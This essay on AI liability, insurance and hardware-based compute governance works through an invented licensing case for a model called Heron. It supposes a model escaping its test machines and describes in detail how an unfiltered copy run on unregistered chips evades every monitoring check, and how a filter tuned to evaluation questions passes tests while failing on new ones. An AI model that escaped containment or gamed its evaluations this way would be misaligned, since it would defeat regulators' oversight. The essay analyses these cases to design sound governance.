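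Allen thinks an AI scheme would have to be very different from the nuclear one, because a reactor accident happens in one known place while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. This is a good objection to using the scheme for everyday business losses, but a weaker one for a catastrophe that investigators can trace to one developer's model, since there are few frontier developers and regulators know who they are. But tracing the cause may be hard, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes about what counts as an AI incident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which favours the nuclear comparison, concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear accident.

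### Losses that leave no one to claim

Insurance needs a solvent insurer, a working court and someone alive to receive the money. If an AI system killed everyone, none of these would exist. Neither developers nor insurers would have to pay for that outcome, so they can leave it out of their calculations. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) acknowledges that a government couldn't pay either.

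Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes collecting the money earlier. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance for training and deploying advanced systems. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

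His main tool for uninsurable harm is punitive damages, which a court adds to the compensation for a smaller accident. As Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In its simplest form,

punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of a related smaller accident.

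A model might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million. It might also have a 1% chance of causing a related accident that does $10 million in damage. The punitive damages for that accident would be $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion. The developer would then expect in advance to pay 1% of $10 billion, which is the $100 million otherwise missing from its expected liability.

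The award in this example is a thousand times the actual damage, but in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. An award of $10 billion could also bankrupt a smaller developer, which brings back the original problem. Trout adds that juries would produce erratic estimates of catastrophic risk, and that developers might get a better return from spending on good lawyers than on safety.

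Developers could also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would give most weight to accidents whose prevention also reduces the risk of catastrophe, but a court would need to identify those accidents.

Trout proposes separate schemes for insurable and uninsurable catastrophes. Under the first, developers alone would be liable, up to a cap, for events that caused or could easily have caused a catastrophe, whether or not they were at fault. They would have to carry insurance for this liability. Trout wants the cap to be well above what developers could pay, but doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make them more careful.

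For uninsurable catastrophes, the government would charge developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, experts would earn a bonus for giving answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 30% of experts answer "1 in 1,000" but respondents predicted on average that 15% would, those who gave that answer earn the bonus. In theory, experts then earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. A developer could still lower its fee by understating the risk, so the government might ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

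The fees would help to fund safety research through *quadratic financing*. If developers contribute amounts a, b and so on to a project, its total funding becomes

(√a + √b + …)².

The formula favours research that many developers find useful. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The government would add nothing if one developer gave the $4 million alone.

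Trout calls for more tests of both the survey and the funding formula. Even if both work, the fee only makes dangerous training more expensive. A rich developer could pay it and train a model that might kill everyone, unless permission is refused.

Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), recommends an insurance mandate limited to a few major developers and to catastrophic risks. One specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, would cover all of these developers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool their safety research. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Dattani co-founded and which sells AI insurance, so both have a commercial interest in the idea. Trout states that the company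 did not fund the research.

*Catastrophe bonds* could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors receive high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed, but there is no comparable measurement for an AI disaster.

### Cover on sale in late 2026

Many ordinary business policies still cover AI losses because nothing in them excludes AI. Insurers are now adding exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader exclusion, for claims arising from "any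 actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Allen reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. A filing gives an insurer the right to use an exclusion, but some insurers may never do so. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if insurers impose such exclusions.

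Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and Allen puts the usual limit for specialist products at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which would pay at most 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

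According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic similarly warns in the registration statement for its share sale that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The insurance market's low coverage limits support this warning, although a company selling shares has a legal reason to list every risk. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement.

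OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered *captives*, subsidiaries that insure their own parent. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it doesn't provide an independent judgement of the risk, because the developer in effect sets its own premium. Trout therefore would not let developers use a pure captive to meet an insurance mandate.

Specialist insurers examine their customers. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, and Beazley's underwriters ask a structured set of questions about how a company manages AI. Some policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models. The insurers set these terms themselves, and Allen finds no widely accepted standard for them.

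### Laws and bills

No US law or prominent federal bill appears to make insurance a condition for deploying a frontier model. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on disclosure and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Baker Botts mentions no duty to insure in its summary of Anthropic's draft bill. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software but does not require software makers to buy insurance.

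American officials have shown more interest in liability. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety, which leaves open who will pay. David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary accord. If a company reported a safety problem internally under the accord, its insurer could in some cases refuse to cover its directors against lawsuits. That would give directors a personal reason to fix the problem, but it could also discourage staff from recording it.

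In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports. Courts and insurers could use such a duty as a benchmark, though the negotiators had not defined "reasonable".

Allen wants the federal government to share catastrophic AI losses with insurers, as it has for terrorism since 2002. The industry would pay up to a fixed total and the government would cover losses above it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance like the nuclear industry's. A government guarantee could make such a mandate possible by leading insurers to sell cover they otherwise wouldn't. But if developers paid too little for the guarantee, taxpayers would be subsidising the risk.

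### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance can also make customers less careful, since the insurer pays for their mistakes. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Trout's 2025 article weighs it against what insurers do to prevent losses, such as inspections, lower prices for safer customers and refusals to insure the least safe. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

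The most familiar evidence that insurance can improve safety comes from cars and buildings. US motor insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. Building owners follow fire codes partly because they can't get insurance otherwise. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites the fall in road deaths per mile over the 20th century, though insurers deserve only part of the credit because roads, medicine and traffic laws also improved.

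Cyber insurance is the strongest evidence against the view that insurers make their customers safer. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, as summarised by Allen, concludes that insurers largely failed to improve their customers' security. They competed on price and breadth of cover, asked superficial questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. By paying ransoms, they may also have helped to finance the criminals.

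Market structure may explain much of the difference. A cyber insurer that demanded expensive precautions could lose the customer to a competitor, while American Nuclear Insurers had no competitors. Trout also expects insurance to help most with harm to people who aren't a company's customers, because customers already punish a company whose product harms them. A pathogen designed with a model's help would harm people who had never used the model, so by this reasoning the weapons-test example is a good case for compulsory insurance.

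However, nuclear plants also had a strict public regulator, and accidents are too rare to show how much the insurers contributed. A reactor also stays much the same for decades. If an AI developer replaces its best model every few months, an insurer's inspectors could spend most of their time learning about systems that are about to be retired. The evidence supports trying a single mutual insurer for frontier developers, but not using it to replace a regulator.

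### Attested records as evidence for insurers

A 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, which Allen cites, found that underwriters collect little data on how their customers use AI and often can't tell whether a customer uses it at all. Insurers know even less about models with restricted access. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says insurers of such models have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

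Attested records, which a chip signs to show what it ran, could fill part of this gap. A policy covering only a listed model could include the fingerprint of the model's weights and the settings of its filter. The insurer could then check every month that the developer was still running the system it insured. It could also charge more for heavier use, as some motor insurers do with devices that track driving. After an accident, the records could show whether the filter was on.

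The records would be less useful for pricing catastrophe coverage. Even a perfect record of a year without a catastrophe doesn't show whether the annual risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, since the year would probably pass without one in either case. The records could still help insurers learn from smaller failures if developers reported those failures and insurers shared the data.

Developers may hesitate to keep such detailed records because victims' lawyers could demand them in court, so a law that made insurance compulsory would have to make the records compulsory too. It would also have to say what happens when the records show that the developer broke the terms of its policy. If the developer had switched off the biology filter for one customer, the insurer would normally refuse to pay, and the victims would lose their compensation because of a breach they knew nothing about. The law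 could require the insurer to pay the victims and let it recover the money from the developer, but insurers would charge higher premiums to cover the risk of not getting it back.

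## How the conditions combine in one deployment decision

A regulator deciding whether a model may go into service has to combine the answers from all these conditions, and some answers depend on others. In this invented case, a developer has just trained a model called Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations. Heron is the same size as the example model in earlier sections, so its weights take up 200 gigabytes. The developer wants to serve it on 1,000 chips, with a biology filter switched on, in a country that requires a licence before launch, unlike the United States and the EU.

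### From the end of training to public service

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who supplies it | Who decides | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends | Does the law cover Heron? | Operations used, compared with chip-hours | Developer and data-centre owner | Authority | The authority treats Heron as covered |
| Before risky tests | Could Heron get out of the test machines? | Network isolation, a working stop switch, reviewed logs | Embedded evaluator | Authority | No tests and no wide internal use |
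| Evaluation | Do Heron and its filter meet the agreed standard? | Signed results with fingerprints of the weights and filter | Outside evaluators | Authority | No licence |
| Insurance | Is there money to pay for harm? | The policy and a certificate | Insurer, relying on an audit | Insurer, then authority | No licence |
| Launch | Which chips will serve Heron, and where are they? | Register entries and location checks | Chip maker and developer | Authority | Unlisted chips get no chip licence |
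| Every month | Do customers get the registered system, and do the chips do anything else? | Signed answers, re-run samples, an account of chip-hours | Developer, with a verifier testing samples | Authority | Chip licences run out |
| Update | Could the change raise a risk? | A description of the change and repeated tests | Developer and evaluators | Authority | The old version stays in service |
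| Suspected breach | What ran, where and for whom? | Logs, inspections, interviews | Inspectors, evaluator and staff | Authority, subject to a court | The authority assumes the worst |

In Heron's case, the first signed test report covers the weights but leaves out the filter's settings. The authority sends it back because the developer could loosen the filter after launch without changing anything in the register. The evaluators repeat the filter tests and sign a complete report.

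The evaluation takes three weeks, and the insurer, which waits for the report before starting, takes two more. The containment check, the corrected report and the chip licences add another week, so Heron launches six weeks after training ends. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, Heron would earn about $215,000 a day from 43 billion tokens, so the delay costs roughly $9 million in sales. The insurer could save much of its two weeks by reading the evaluators' drafts.

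### What each condition takes for granted

The authority issues chip licences only for registered chips, so withholding a licence has no effect on an unregistered chip unless that chip has its own licence meter.

A fingerprint shows that customers are getting the version the evaluators tested, but it can't make up for a bad test. Suppose the developer tuned Heron's filter on questions much like those in the evaluation. The filter stops 95% of dangerous requests in the test but only 70% of new ones, so six times as many get through. The fingerprints still match every month because nobody has changed the filter.

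The same mistake would lead the insurer to underestimate claims. If it relied on the 95% figure and expected $2 million a year in claims from such requests, it should have expected $12 million. An auditor who only confirmed that the developer had run the test and recorded the score correctly would not have noticed the mistake. Scher and Thiergart expect basic tools for matching a tested model to a deployed one to be available soon, but they warn that the science of evaluation is still in its early stages.

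Conditions that build on each other also add up differently from overlapping evidence. When six methods look for the same violation, a cheater has to get past all of them. When each condition relies on the one before, a single error can undo the result. Suppose the authority is 95% sure that the chip register is complete, 90% sure that the evaluation is sound, 95% sure that the served system matches, and 90% sure that the audit is right. If errors are independent, the chance that everything is right is

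0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 73%.

Fingerprints that were 99.9% reliable would raise this only to 77%, while an equally reliable evaluation would raise it to 81%. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the weakest part, which is currently more likely to be the evaluation than the cryptography.

### A breach on unlisted chips

Five months after the launch, a drug company asks for Heron without the biology filter, which keeps blocking its legitimate research. The developer agrees and runs an unfiltered copy on 64 old chips that it had reported as scrapped. This breaks two terms of the licence, since the filter is off and the chips are not on the register.

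The monthly checks all find nothing wrong. Inspectors pick serial numbers from the register, so they never look for the 64 chips, and the location servers send challenges only to registered chips. These 64 old chips have no licence meters and keep running. The verifier re-runs samples from the 1,000 declared chips, whose records are true and account for all their hours. The drug company gets no signed statements with its answers and has no reason to complain. After another month with no apparent problems, the insurer lowers the premium.

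These half a dozen results are not separate confirmations, because they all start from the same false register. Electricity use would not reveal the old chips either, because they draw about 64 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary businesses. Eventually, a technician who remembers moving the racks tells the embedded evaluator, who asks for proof that the chips were destroyed and finds none. If the register had required that proof when the developer reported the chips as scrapped, the false entry would have stood out months earlier.

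### Choosing a consequence

The authority sends inspectors without warning to unplug the 64 chips and secure the logs, and then decides what to do about Heron's licence. Suspending the licence would stop the filtered service on the 1,000 listed chips but leave the unfiltered copy running. A written notice would give the developer time to wipe the old machines.

Outsiders can easily check that chips have been unplugged. Scher and Thiergart note that chips stacked on a table instead of installed in racks are plainly not in use. Cutting the power to a whole data centre is much cruder, because it could also stop important services unrelated to AI, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips in separate facilities.

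The table lists increasingly severe consequences for Heron, with the cost of imposing each one on a developer that turns out to be innocent. The costs are illustrative and are mostly lost sales.

| Consequence | What it means for Heron | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer has to explain a failed check | $30,000, for 30 days of staff time |
| Limits on use | No biology questions for two weeks, affecting 5% of sales | $150,000 |
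| Suspension | No service for 18 days | $3.9 million |
| Revocation | No service for 90 days while the developer applies again | $19 million |
| Shutdown | The data centre also loses power for those 90 days | $19 million plus other users' losses, and $30 million more if the shutdown destroys the chips |

Customers who depend on the model could lose more than the developer does. A hospital that uses Heron to sort urgent messages, for instance, would need a substitute the same day.

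How sure the authority should be before it acts depends on these costs. If a consequence prevents harm H when the breach is real and costs C when it isn't, it is worth imposing when the probability of a breach is above

C ÷ (C + H).

With $100 million of harm at stake, suspension is worthwhile above a probability of about 4%, revocation above 16%, and a shutdown that destroys the chips above 33%. These figures assume that each consequence prevents the same harm. Suspension prevents most of that harm while the investigation continues, so the authority can suspend on fairly weak evidence but should wait for proof before it revokes.

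Even a 4% threshold rules out suspending a model after a single failed check, because an honest developer will fail about three of 300 checks if the error rate is 1%. One failure should lead to a notice and a more careful test.

One consequence can also trigger another. If the insurer cancels Heron's cover because of a rumour, the developer no longer meets the terms of its licence, the authority stops renewing the chip licences, and the service ends without any official having weighed the evidence. The law could prevent this by keeping the policy in force for, say, 30 days after the insurer gives notice.

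Congress has not created such a ladder, but the US government has used export controls to similar effect. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required an export licence for any foreign person to use them, even inside the United States. According to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*, Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Mythos.

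The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. It is disputed whether the order was a false alarm. Anthropic maintained that it came from a misunderstanding about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the company had taken steps to address the risks. Either way, a restriction on some users became a suspension for all because the developer could not tell which users the restriction covered. A regulator that wants to use the milder consequences must first make sure that developers can carry them out.

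Access returned more gradually. The government let more than 100 trusted companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again a few days before it lifted the controls. Ordinary customers then regained access to Fable 5, while Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted US organisations.

### What a regulator could use today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's survey of April 2026, classifies 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. The scale has four points:

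- *currently deployable*: a working prototype or product exists
- *near-term*: the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research
- *requires R&D*: the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype
- *speculative*: nobody has a clear plan for building it

Nine of the 20 have at least one version that is currently deployable. Four of these are for monitoring, four are for enforcement, and one, sending people to inspect the site, is for verification. The table arranges some of the ratings by what the authority in Heron's case would have to do.

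| Task | Usable today | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Trade data, site inspections | Chip registers and location checks by signal delay (near-term), tamper-resistant location hardware (R&D) |
| Find out what they ran | Cloud billing records, rough power readings, workload classification with cooperative operators | Secure operation counters and proofs of training (R&D) |
| Confirm a claim about a workload | Site inspections | Attestation with commercial hardware (near-term), attestation that withstands a state (R&D) |
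| Stop the service | Cloud companies cutting off customers, export controls | Chip licences and off-switches (R&D), approval of training runs by several parties' keys (speculative) |

An authority that had to license Heron today could do so without most of the hardware. It could send inspectors, compare Heron's answers with those of a reference copy, and require the cloud company to end the rental if the developer lost its licence. This would work reasonably well for a developer with a reputation to protect, but work would be easier to hide than in the invented case.

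Ansari also matches the mechanisms to four settings: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a treaty with its own inspectors, and industry self-regulation. Domestic regulation can rely mostly on mechanisms that exist or soon will, such as cloud records and customer identity checks. A treaty would need secure operation counters, proofs of training, FlexHEG devices, off-switches, inspections and controls on the chip supply chain. The first four have no working prototypes, which supports Ansari's main finding that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are still in research, but inspections and some supply-chain controls are usable now.

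These ratings are one author's reading of published work. Ansari did not survey experts, chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, and acknowledges that secret research may be further ahead. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, use a three-point scale on which "low" means no working prototype exists. Scher and Thiergart rate feasibility and also estimate how long each mechanism would take to design and introduce.

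| Mechanism | Ansari | Barnett and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspections | Currently deployable | High | High, under 1 year |
| Location checks | Near-term for software | Low for secure hardware | High for signal delay, 2–4 years |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Requires R&D | Not rated separately | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Monitoring or limits built into chips | Requires R&D | Low | Medium for FlexHEG, 2–5 years |

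The estimates agree that inspections are ready and that controls in chips are not. They differ on location checks largely because they rate different things. A simple delay check is much easier to build than one that withstands a state with physical access to the chip. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

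Agreement among the three assessments is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Aaron Scher co-wrote the two besides Ansari's, and Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues when rating inspections and on-chip counters.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to hardware governance is adoption, not technical feasibility. It proposes subsidising the first chips with built-in controls for public services such as national health systems, where this would be politically easiest. The argument fits delay-based location checks well. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, so neither money nor technology is much of an obstacle. The argument fits off-switches and proofs of training poorly, because nobody has built them.

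There may not be enough time to build controls into chips. Ansari expects governments to lose their leverage over chip design as manufacturing spreads to more countries and training spreads to smaller clusters. This would happen by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. A programme begun now would not put controls into enough chips before mid-2032, which is too late in the pessimistic case.

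### Open weights, uncovered chips and other countries

If the developer had published Heron's weights, revoking the developer's licence would shut down only its own service. Anyone with a copy could still run the model without the filter, and nobody could recall or repair the copies. Barnett and colleagues rate limits on open release as technically ready, but give their lowest rating to making models run only on particular hardware and to preventing users from fine-tuning them for dangerous purposes. The authority therefore has to decide whether to allow open release before the weights are published. Its evaluators should test the model without the filter, and again after trying to fine-tune it for the dangerous task.

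Chip licences would do little to control copies run on older or consumer hardware. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, Heron takes up 50 gigabytes and fits on three gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each card reads 10^12 bytes a second, the three together produce about 20 tokens a second, enough to serve one user slowly. The example uses 32 chips per copy to serve many customers at once.

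Barnett and colleagues consider limiting sales of such hardware or monitoring it, but rate these methods as low in readiness. They hope consumer computers can remain exempt unless dangerous models have already spread or need very little computing power. Ansari cites a warning that lowering metering thresholds enough to catch small models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

Data centres in countries outside an agreement are another gap. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only one would restrict those countries' access to cloud computing, and only one would control exports of chips not made for AI. One proposal would monitor every cluster above 16 H100 chips, but satellites reliably find only data centres with more than about 10,000. Within a participating country, inspectors and informants can find some of the clusters between those sizes. If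 Heron's developer moved its 64 old chips to a country that had not joined, the authority could still fine the company at home but could not send anyone to unplug them.
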